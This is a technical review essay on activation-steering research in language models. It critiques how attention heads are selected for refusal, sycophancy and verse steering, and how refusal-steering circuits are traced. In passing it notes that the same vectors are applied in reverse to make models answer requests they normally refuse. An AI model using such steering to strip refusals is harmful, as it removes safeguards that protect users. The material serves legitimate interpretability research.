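To compare two selections overall, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues paired the selections' success rates at each of 3,240 settings (27 combinations times 120 values of k and α). They then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. Comparing activation patching with the probes gave p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴³, and comparing it with random heads gave p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

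These p-values would be right if the 3,240 pairs were independent, but they aren't. If steering at strength 7 turns the response to a prompt into a refusal, steering at strength 8 usually will too, and the top 6% of heads include all of the top 5%. Testing strengths 7.1, 7.2 and so on would multiply the number of pairs by about ten and shrink the p-values further without adding any prompts. In addition, 270 of the pairs compare a selection with itself, since every method steers the same heads at k = 100%.

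Counting each combination once gives weaker evidence. Activation patching did significantly better than the probes in 16 of the 27 combinations and appears to have done worse in six, where the one-sided p-value is 1.0. A sign test that leaves out the five unclear cases gives p ≈ 0.03. Against random heads, the corresponding counts are 23 and two, with two unclear, and p ≈ 0.00001. Even these p-values overstate the evidence, because the combinations share prompts and models. The advantage over random heads still looks solid, but the advantage over probes, though real on average in this experiment, might not hold for other tasks.

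The tests also don't account for chance in which random heads were drawn. In OLMo, steering for refusal with difference in means at α = 10 succeeded on 22% of prompts with a random 6% of heads, 90% with a random 9% and 82% with a random 10%. The 9% set also did better than its neighbours at lower strengths, so noise in the judge's verdicts probably isn't the cause. More likely, the experiment used one random draw for each share of heads, and the 9% draw happened to include influential ones. Twenty draws per share would show how often random selection does as well as the ranking.

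An experimenter can compute a valid interval for the difference in average success between the two selections from responses she already has. She draws 50 prompts with replacement from the original 50, recomputes the difference on those prompts, and repeats this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences shows how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. It doesn't show whether the result holds for new tasks or models, and the experiment has only three of each.

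A replication by another group would be stronger evidence than any reanalysis. The July 2025 workshop paper by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues doesn't qualify, because the same four people wrote it and its favourable result for knockouts doesn't match the later result.

### Best settings and the 80% claim

An average over 120 settings rewards a selection that works across many strengths and shares of heads. A practitioner will use only one setting, and the best one can tell a different story. The paper's heat maps for refusal in OLMo with difference-in-means steering show this well. The averages below are calculated from them:

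| Heads chosen by | Average over 120 settings | 3% of heads at α = 10 | Best setting with under 10% of heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 55% | 82% | 94% |
| Probes | 58% | 88% | 94% |
| Knockouts | 41% | 26% | 96% |
| Random choice | 28% | 48% | 90% |

Knockouts average far lower than attribution patching, but their best setting is slightly better. Random heads average half as much as attribution patching, though their best result is only 4 points lower, or two prompts out of 50. For this model and task, a good ranking mainly lets the engineer steer fewer heads. An engineer willing to steer 9% of the heads could have picked them at random and, with some luck, done about as well.

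The average also depends on which values of k it includes. Two of the 12 values are half and all of the heads, where the ranking matters little or not at all. Without those two, the averages in this example are 50% for attribution patching, 54% for probes, 33% for knockouts and 18% for random heads, so the published averages understate how much worse random selection does with small sets of heads.

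Sankaranarayanan and colleagues claim that steering at most 5% of heads gives at least 80% success in every task except refusal in SOLAR. Their table of best settings lists the highest success rate for each combination, with the share of heads that achieved it. Each entry is the best result of the three GCM variants:

| Task and steering method | OLMo | Qwen | SOLAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal, difference in means | 96% (9% of heads) | 94% (9%) | 64% (8%) |
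| Refusal, mean steering | 98% (6%) | 100% (6%) | 48% (9%) |
| Refusal, ReFT | 74% (4%) | 100% (3%) | 44% (3%) |
| Sycophancy, difference in means | 100% (6%) | 100% (2%) | 100% (1%) |
| Sycophancy, mean steering | 98% (7%) | 100% (2%) | 98% (5%) |
| Sycophancy, ReFT | 100% (8%) | 100% (1%) | 72% (8%) |
| Verse, difference in means | 94% (9%) | 96% (9%) | 96% (8%) |
| Verse, mean steering | 28% (6%) | 98% (7%) | 88% (7%) |
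| Verse, ReFT | 100% (1%) | 100% (4%) | 10% (8%) |

Only eight of the 27 entries reach 80% success with 5% of heads or fewer. Another 12 reach 80% with 6 to 9% of heads, and seven never reach it. The claim is therefore false if it covers every steering method.

The claim holds up better if only one steering method has to succeed for each model and task. The table alone then supports it for five of the nine model-task pairs. The heat maps add refusal and sycophancy in OLMo, where steering fewer heads than the most successful setting also works. Refusal reaches 86% success with 5% of heads, and sycophancy reaches 88% with 3%. SOLAR's refusal task is the stated exception. The table doesn't settle whether the claim holds for verse in SOLAR, where the best settings use 7 or 8% of heads.

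The models differ more than the overall averages suggest. ReFT turned every prose answer into acceptable verse in OLMo and Qwen, but only 10% in SOLAR. Mean steering on verse reached 98% in Qwen and 28% in OLMo. Only difference-in-means steering, at its best setting, worked on verse in all three models, so it is the safest choice for a first attempt on a new model. It still needs a fresh test each time, since it reached only 64% on refusal in SOLAR.

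### New datasets

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested whether the steering carries over to new prompts by applying GCM's best selections with difference-in-means steering to three other datasets. They drew three samples of 100 prompts from each dataset.

| Task | New prompts | Best success on the original prompts | Success on the new prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Harmless requests from Alpaca | 64–96% | 40–80% |
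| Sycophancy | Experts who state an opinion and ask for the model's view | 100% | 10–30% |
| Verse | Creative writing prompts from Reddit | 94–96% | 20–80% |

The ranges cover the three models. Some decline is normal after choosing the best of many settings, but a fall from 100% to at most 30% is far too large to be explained by that choice alone. The task that looked easiest transferred worst, which would make sense if its heads carry sentiment in general.

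Transfer may also suffer because the experiment computes a separate steering vector for each token position and applies it at the same position in the new prompt. In the style pairs, the instruction "Respond in prose." always occupies the same positions. A prompt from Reddit may have unrelated words there, and a prompt longer than those in the original pairs has positions with no vector. An experimenter could test this by averaging the vectors over positions, or by steering only the markers at the end of the prompt, which every prompt shares.

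The transfer results compare steering GCM's heads with steering every head, but not with steering heads chosen by probes or at random. They show that some control carries over to new prompts. Without the probe and random baselines, they can't show that the causal ranking is the reason, so a practitioner should include both in her own transfer test.

### Whether selection is needed

The simplest alternative to choosing heads is to steer all of them. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues added the unscaled difference-in-means vector (α = 1) to every head and compared this with steering selected heads at higher strengths. The two approaches had comparable success on the original prompts, though results varied by model and task. Steering every head also worked on some of the new datasets.

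In the heat map for refusal in OLMo, steering every head succeeded on 76% of prompts at α = 1 and 98% at α = 4. The best result for any GCM selection of under 10% of heads was 96%. The best results for the GCM selections were each picked from 90 settings, while the best for steering every head was picked from ten.

Low strengths probably suffice when every head is steered because at α = 1 each head shifts by the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, as it does on average when the instruction changes. Shifting all 1,600 heads this way roughly recreates the model's state under the other prompt. The match isn't exact because later heads already react to the changes in earlier ones and then receive their own shift on top. Steering 80 heads at α = 8 has to produce the same change through 5% of the heads, and pushes each of them well outside its usual range.

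Results on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fit this account. Steering every head at α = 1 lowered scores very little, whereas the GCM variants that found the smallest sets of heads tended to lower them most. These results count somewhat against the idea that a small, well-targeted edit does less harm to a model's other abilities.

The MMLU losses are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a more effective selection changes the model more at any given k and α, so it may do more damage simply because it works better. To compare selections fairly, the experimenter finds the mildest setting at which each one succeeds on 80% of prompts, then measures MMLU there. Second, a model steered to refuse may refuse exam questions, and one steered towards verse may answer in verse, which would lower the score without any loss of knowledge. The experimenter can see how much of the drop comes from the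 behaviour itself by running MMLU with the instruction "Respond in verse." and no steering.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues accept that selecting heads may not be necessary for control, but give two reasons to keep doing it. The first is that steering every head is brittle and sometimes makes responses less fluent or less relevant. The heat maps support this at high steering strengths. For sycophancy in OLMo, steering every head succeeded on 36 to 56% of prompts at strengths from 7 to 10, while steering the 6% of heads chosen by activation patching succeeded on 94 to 100%. For refusal in Qwen, steering every head never succeeded at strengths 9 and 10.

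The objection is weaker at low strengths, because success already requires top marks for fluency and relevance. A setting that succeeds on 98% of prompts can't be damaging many of those responses. Steering only the selected heads works over a wider range of strengths, which is useful when the engineer has no time to tune. If she can try five strengths between 1 and 5, she may not need to rank the heads.

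Their other reason is that selection may be necessary for harder goals, such as steering several concepts at once or controlling a finer distinction than verse against prose. Steering every head should work best on tasks like theirs, which involve a single variable. If an engineer wanted answers that were both in verse and critical of the user's poem, steering every head would add two vectors in each head, where they could interfere. Using a separate set of heads for each edit might prevent this. The experiment doesn't include such a task, so this is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test with the existing haiku prompts and style instructions.

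Work on stored facts has raised the same doubt about selection. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) for the finding that a small, targeted change to a model's factual recall can succeed without first locating where the fact is stored. They call their own result stronger, apparently because their change doesn't have to be small. Both results separate using mediation analysis to explain a model's behavior from using it to control that behavior. A ranking can correctly identify the heads through which an instruction affects the response, but an engineer may control the response just as well without the ranking.

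## Tracing how a steering vector changes each token

An engineer whose steering works may still want to know how, for example to find out why it fails on some prompts. GCM ranks heads before anyone has steered the model, whereas explaining steering that already works means looking for the paths along which it changes the response. Cheng and colleagues developed a method for this and applied it to refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Where the two versions of their paper differ, the figures below come from the revised one.

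Cheng and colleagues compare a steered and an unsteered run of the same prompt, instead of runs on two prompts, so all positions line up and the runs differ only in the steering vector. Their main vector is a difference-in-means vector from harmful and harmless requests. They add it to the residual stream after one layer, at every position of the prompt and the response. With this vector, the three models refused 97–100% of harmless requests. They also steer in the reverse direction, towards answering requests that the models normally refuse, and several of their averages cover both directions.

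### Scoring every connection

For steering towards refusal, the method has five steps:

1. Generate a response with and without steering, and keep the prompts on which steering turns an answer into a refusal.
2. Feed the recorded refusal back in by teacher forcing, once with steering and once without, and note each run's most likely next token at every position.
3. Skip the positions where the two runs favour the same token. At the others, compute the logit difference m = logit(steered choice) − logit(unsteered choice).
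4. Score every connection between components by how much it contributes to the change in m.
5. Average the scores over positions and responses.

They repeat the procedure on the recorded unsteered answer.

A connection runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so a head in layer 16 has a connection to every MLP block from layer 16 onwards, to every head in later layers and to the final step that computes the logits. The analysis excludes connections before the steering layer because activations there are the same in both runs.

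The score of the connection from u to v is

score(u → v) = (u_steered − u_unsteered) · average of ∂m/∂v over ten steering strengths

This is an integrated gradient, like the one for single heads, but it takes little computation because increasing the strength of one vector moves the whole model from its unsteered to its steered state. Ten forward and backward passes per recorded response therefore score all connections together. Cheng and colleagues use the midpoints of ten equal steps (5%, 15% and so on up to 95% of the full strength), which give a smaller error than endpoints for the same computation.

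The formula also allows a check that the paper doesn't mention. At each counted position, the scores of all connections leaving the steering layer should add up to roughly the total change in m. If they don't, the code has an error or ten steps are too few.

### A refusal of five tokens

In this invented example, the prompt is "Name a fruit." The unsteered model answers "Apple" and the steered model writes "I cannot help with that."

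| Recorded text so far | Steered choice | Unsteered choice | m with steering | m without steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (none) | I | Apple | 3 | −6 |
| I | cannot | like | 2 | −1 |
| I cannot | help | help | skipped | skipped |
| I cannot help | with | with | skipped | skipped |
| I cannot help with | that | that | skipped | skipped |

Steering raises m by 9 at the first position and by 3 at the second. The unsteered model would also choose the other three tokens after "I cannot", so they need no further explanation.

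Suppose a connection from a head in layer 16 to the MLP block in layer 18 carries a single number, which steering raises by 2. At the first position, the gradients at the ten steering strengths are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.46, so the connection's score is 2 × 0.46 = 0.92. Using only the first gradient would have given 0.2, because the model hardly responds to this number until the steering is stronger. If the connection scores 0.30 at the second position, its average over the response's two positions is 0.61. A real connection carries a vector at every position of the text so far, so the experimenter multiplies the change in each component by its average gradient and adds up the products.

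Skipping matters a lot in practice. For Gemma, the two runs disagreed at 40,473 of apparently 153,896 positions, or about 26%.

### How small a circuit carries the effect

A circuit is the set of connections responsible for a behaviour. To build one with n connections, Cheng and colleagues take the n with the highest scores, discard any that don't lie on a path from the steering layer to the output, and replace those with the next highest-scoring ones.

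To test the circuit, they steer the model but hold every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. Write m(C) for the logit difference in this run, m(M) for the fully steered model and m(∅) for the unsteered one. Faithfulness is the share of the steering effect that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose a circuit in the fruit example gives m(C) = 2.1 at the first position and 1.4 at the second. Its faithfulness is 8.1/9 = 0.90 and 2.4/3 = 0.80, for an average of 0.85, which is the level Cheng and colleagues require. They needed about a tenth of the connections to reach it:

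| Model | Connections from the steering layer on | Connections in the circuit | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

Random circuits of twice the size stayed below 10% faithfulness in the two smaller models, so the scores clearly identify connections that matter.

Steering only the connections outside the circuit had almost no effect, possibly because little of the steering reached the rest of the network. By the paper's counts, the circuits contain about 38% of the connections that leave the steering layer in Gemma, 58% in Llama and 62% in Qwen, presumably the strongest ones. The result therefore may not show that the model has no second route, since later connections outside the circuit might still carry the steering if it reached them.

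A faithfulness of 85% doesn't guarantee that the model still refuses. If full steering raises m from −9 to 1, a circuit that recovers 85% of the change raises it only to −0.5, and the model picks the unsteered token. Faithfulness is also measured on recorded responses, so the experimenter must generate new responses with only the circuit steered to test whether it is enough to produce a refusal.

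She should also test on new prompts. Cheng and colleagues take the responses for scoring and for measuring faithfulness from the same two test sets, and they don't mention splitting the sets between the two uses.

Their test is strict in one respect, because it keeps only the selected connections. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this more lenient test can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

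Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the connections outside the circuit, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) demonstrates on a well-known circuit in GPT-2. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), some circuits that worked with replacements from a contrasting prompt had zero accuracy with average activations. Unsteered values are the natural replacements for explaining steering, but they leave the rest of the model running normally. So the 10% of connections in the circuit are the ones steering needs to change, and the model may need many others to write a refusal.

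*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports that steering 28–48% of the components preserves 88–101% of the effect. This is compatible with the 10% figure, since a tenth of the connections can still involve most of the components.

### Different vectors, similar circuits

For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two other refusal vectors at the same layer. One maximises the probability of recorded refusals, and the other maximises the probability of a refusal relative to an answer. The vectors point in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but their circuits share about 90% or more of their connections. Two random circuits would share about 10%.

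The circuits found with different steering vectors are also interchangeable. When Cheng and colleagues steered with one vector and kept only the circuit they had found with another, they recovered most of the steering effect. An engineer who switches to a better refusal vector probably doesn't have to trace the circuit again.

It is less certain that these connections are specific to refusal, because any vector added at layer 15 might affect the output through them. Random circuits can't rule this out, because they leave out generally influential connections too. A better control would trace a vector for another behaviour, such as writing in verse, at the same layer. If its circuit also shared 90% of its connections with the refusal circuit, most of the refusal circuit would not be specific to refusal.

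The circuit also may not be the only one that works. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five small models. Circuits from repeated runs on the same kind of input had different connections but did the same computation. The researchers suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. An experimenter tracing steering can do the same by repeating the trace on several random subsets of her responses.

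### What attention copies and where it looks

An attention head has two parts, which researchers call the QK and OV circuits. The QK circuit determines how much weight the head gives each position. The dot products of the current position's query with each position's key are scores that set these attention weights, which sum to 1. The OV circuit determines what the head copies. It takes the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix.

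Steering could act on either part. It could make heads look at different words, or change what they copy from the same words. The places where the strongest connections end suggest the second. The shares below are for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, in that order, and "strongest" means the top 100, 1,000 and 1,500 connections:

| Connections ending in | Share of all connections | Share of the strongest |
| --- | --- | --- |
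| Queries | 46%, 58%, 65% | 0%, 6%, 5% |
| Keys | 23%, 19%, 16% | 0%, 2%, 1% |
| Values | 23%, 19%, 16% | 16%, 32%, 24% |
| MLP blocks | 7%, 3%, 2% | 50%, 53%, 56% |
| Final logits | 1%, 0.3%, 0.3% | 34%, 8%, 14% |

Cheng and colleagues then tested this in free generation. At each new token, they ran the model without steering on the text so far and stored the attention weights of every head. They then ran it with steering, inserted the stored weights and picked the next token. Freezing the weights this way lowered steering success by an average of 8.83 percentage points across the three models and both directions. When steering was used to induce refusal, success fell by 3 points in Gemma, 11 in Llama and 5 in Qwen.

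Other interventions did far more damage, as the refusal rates on harmless requests show:

| Intervention during steering | Gemma | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 97% |
| Freeze the attention weights | 97% | 86% |
| Freeze the value vectors | 43% | 1% |
| Remove the steering vector from the input to the values | 65% | 11% |
| Remove the steering vector from the input to the MLP blocks | 71% | 47% |

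These rates come from a search for refusal phrases, so they don't reveal whether the text stayed coherent.

The frozen attention weights still depend on the text that the steered model has written. After "I cannot", the heads attend to the same tokens as they would in the unsteered model given the same text. The test therefore shows that the vector doesn't need to change attention directly, but it doesn't show that attention stays the same throughout the response.

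A short calculation helps to explain the result. Let x_j be the input to a head at position j, A(t, j) the weight that position t gives to position j, and W the combined value and output matrices. If normalisation is left out and the steering vector s is added everywhere with strength α, the output at position t is

Σ_j A(t, j) (x_j + αs)W = Σ_j A(t, j) x_j W + αsW

The attention weights sum to 1, so the last term doesn't contain them. The head therefore adds αsW to the residual stream whichever tokens it attends to. Cheng and colleagues call sW the head's steering value vector. In their full derivation, normalisation rescales this vector at each position but doesn't change its direction.

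Keys matter so little for the same reason. Adding one vector to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the attention weights don't change. *DISCO* (2025) proves this and shows that steering the queries does change the weights. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that steering through queries can work well, so the finding applies to how these refusal vectors act in the residual stream, not to attention in general.

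It also depends on steering every position. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steer only the prompt, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out that steering an existing token changes both how much attention it receives and what it contributes. When only the prompt is steered, the attention weights no longer drop out of the sum. A later head passes on the steering in proportion to how much it still attends to the prompt, so freezing the weights might well cause a drop of more than 8.83 points.

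The steering value vectors give some indication of what the heads add. Cheng and colleagues compared each one with the vectors that the model uses to predict individual tokens, a technique known as the logit lens. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, the closest tokens included synonyms of "forbidden" with all three steering vectors. Llama's main steering vector had no recognisable meaning under this test, but the value vectors of several Llama heads did. This evidence is weaker than the freezing tests because the researchers picked the displayed tokens by hand. The full list for one Llama head contains "warning" and "alarming", but also "reading", "partners" and "Wein". A blind comparison with lists from random vectors would show how often such words turn up by chance.

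The paper concentrates on attention, but attention is only part of how the vector works. About half of the strongest connections end in MLP blocks, even though such connections are rare. For the main vector, 48–72% of the strongest connections start at attention heads, which fits the idea that heads carry the signal and MLP blocks turn it into a refusal. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the MLP blocks closely.

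### Removing most of the vector

The same gradients show which entries of the steering vector matter. Cheng and colleagues tried setting to zero the entries with the smallest average gradient and, separately, those with the smallest contribution, which is the entry multiplied by its gradient. The printed rule for gradients removes every entry whose gradient is below a threshold. It must mean the gradient's absolute value, because a threshold of zero removes nothing in their results.

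By their estimate, an engineer can remove 85–96% of the entries, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. These are the refusal rates on 200 harmless requests with the main vector:

| Model and share removed | Smallest gradient removed | Smallest contribution removed | Smallest entry removed | Random entries removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, 84% | 99.5% | 100% | 97.5% | 12.5% |
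| Qwen, 88% | 100% | 98.5% | 92.5% | 5% |
| Llama, 96% | 96.5% | 95.5% | 34% | 3.5% |

In Gemma and Qwen, keeping only the largest entries of the steering vector works nearly as well as using gradients to choose which entries to keep. The tests of CAS-BiPO's learned masks lacked this control. Gradients make a large difference only when very few entries remain, as in Llama, where 96% sparsity leaves about 117 of 3,072.

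Cheng and colleagues found that sparse steering vectors worsened a model's predictions of ordinary writing more than full vectors did. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. In Gemma it rose from 12.8 without steering to 17.6 with the full vector and 20.1 with 84% of the vector's entries removed. Llama and Qwen followed the same pattern. Sparse vectors are useful for finding out which dimensions produce the effect, but these results give no reason to prefer them for steering.

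### Early and late tokens

A single average score per connection can't show whether the first words of a refusal depend on different paths from the rest. In the fruit example, a connection that scores 0.8 at the first position and −0.8 at the second would average zero and drop out of the circuit, although it affects both tokens. Averaging can also overrate a connection that has a small effect at many positions.

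*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors in GPT-2 small on prompts with one-word answers. Letting scores of opposite sign cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% between different samples of the data. Favouring many small effects over one large effect changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples. The paper pooled scores over positions in the prompt, but averaging over the tokens of a response can cause the same errors.

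For refusal, we might expect early and late tokens to differ. When Cheng and colleagues trained their other two vectors, training on the first 64 tokens of each response worked much better than training on all 512. They think this is because a refusal usually shows early in the response.

Long texts can also dominate the average. For steering towards refusal in Llama, the recorded refusals supplied 1,051 positions and the recorded answers supplied 7,322. If every position counts equally, the answers get 87% of the weight, even though the steered model wouldn't write them. This may matter less than it seems, since circuits found from one kind of recorded text were mostly about as faithful as circuits found from all kinds.

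The experimenter can analyze early and late tokens separately with only one more backward pass at each steering strength. She sums m over the first five tokens and over the rest, computes gradients for each sum, and builds a circuit from each set of gradients. She then measures how well each circuit recovers the effect on the other group of tokens. If the circuits are interchangeable, a single average over all tokens is enough.

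Researchers don't know how far these findings extend beyond refusal. Cheng and colleagues say that some may be unique to refusal, and the largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters. Evidence from other behaviours is limited. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traced vectors trained to improve reasoning, but only through the last two layers. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it found that no single attention head accounted for attention's part in the effect.

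*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced vectors for concepts such as "bread" to a model's decision about whether it detects an injected concept. Adding a learned vector to the same run shifted the important components towards late layers for all 28 concepts tested. A steering vector's path may therefore change when an engineer steers something else at the same time.

Verse would be a useful next case because the model has to sustain it throughout the response. If the unsteered model continues in verse once the first lines are there, the steered and unsteered runs will agree at most later positions, and the circuit will mainly explain the opening. If it keeps reverting to prose, the runs will disagree at line breaks throughout the poem, and the late tokens will show which connections maintain the style.
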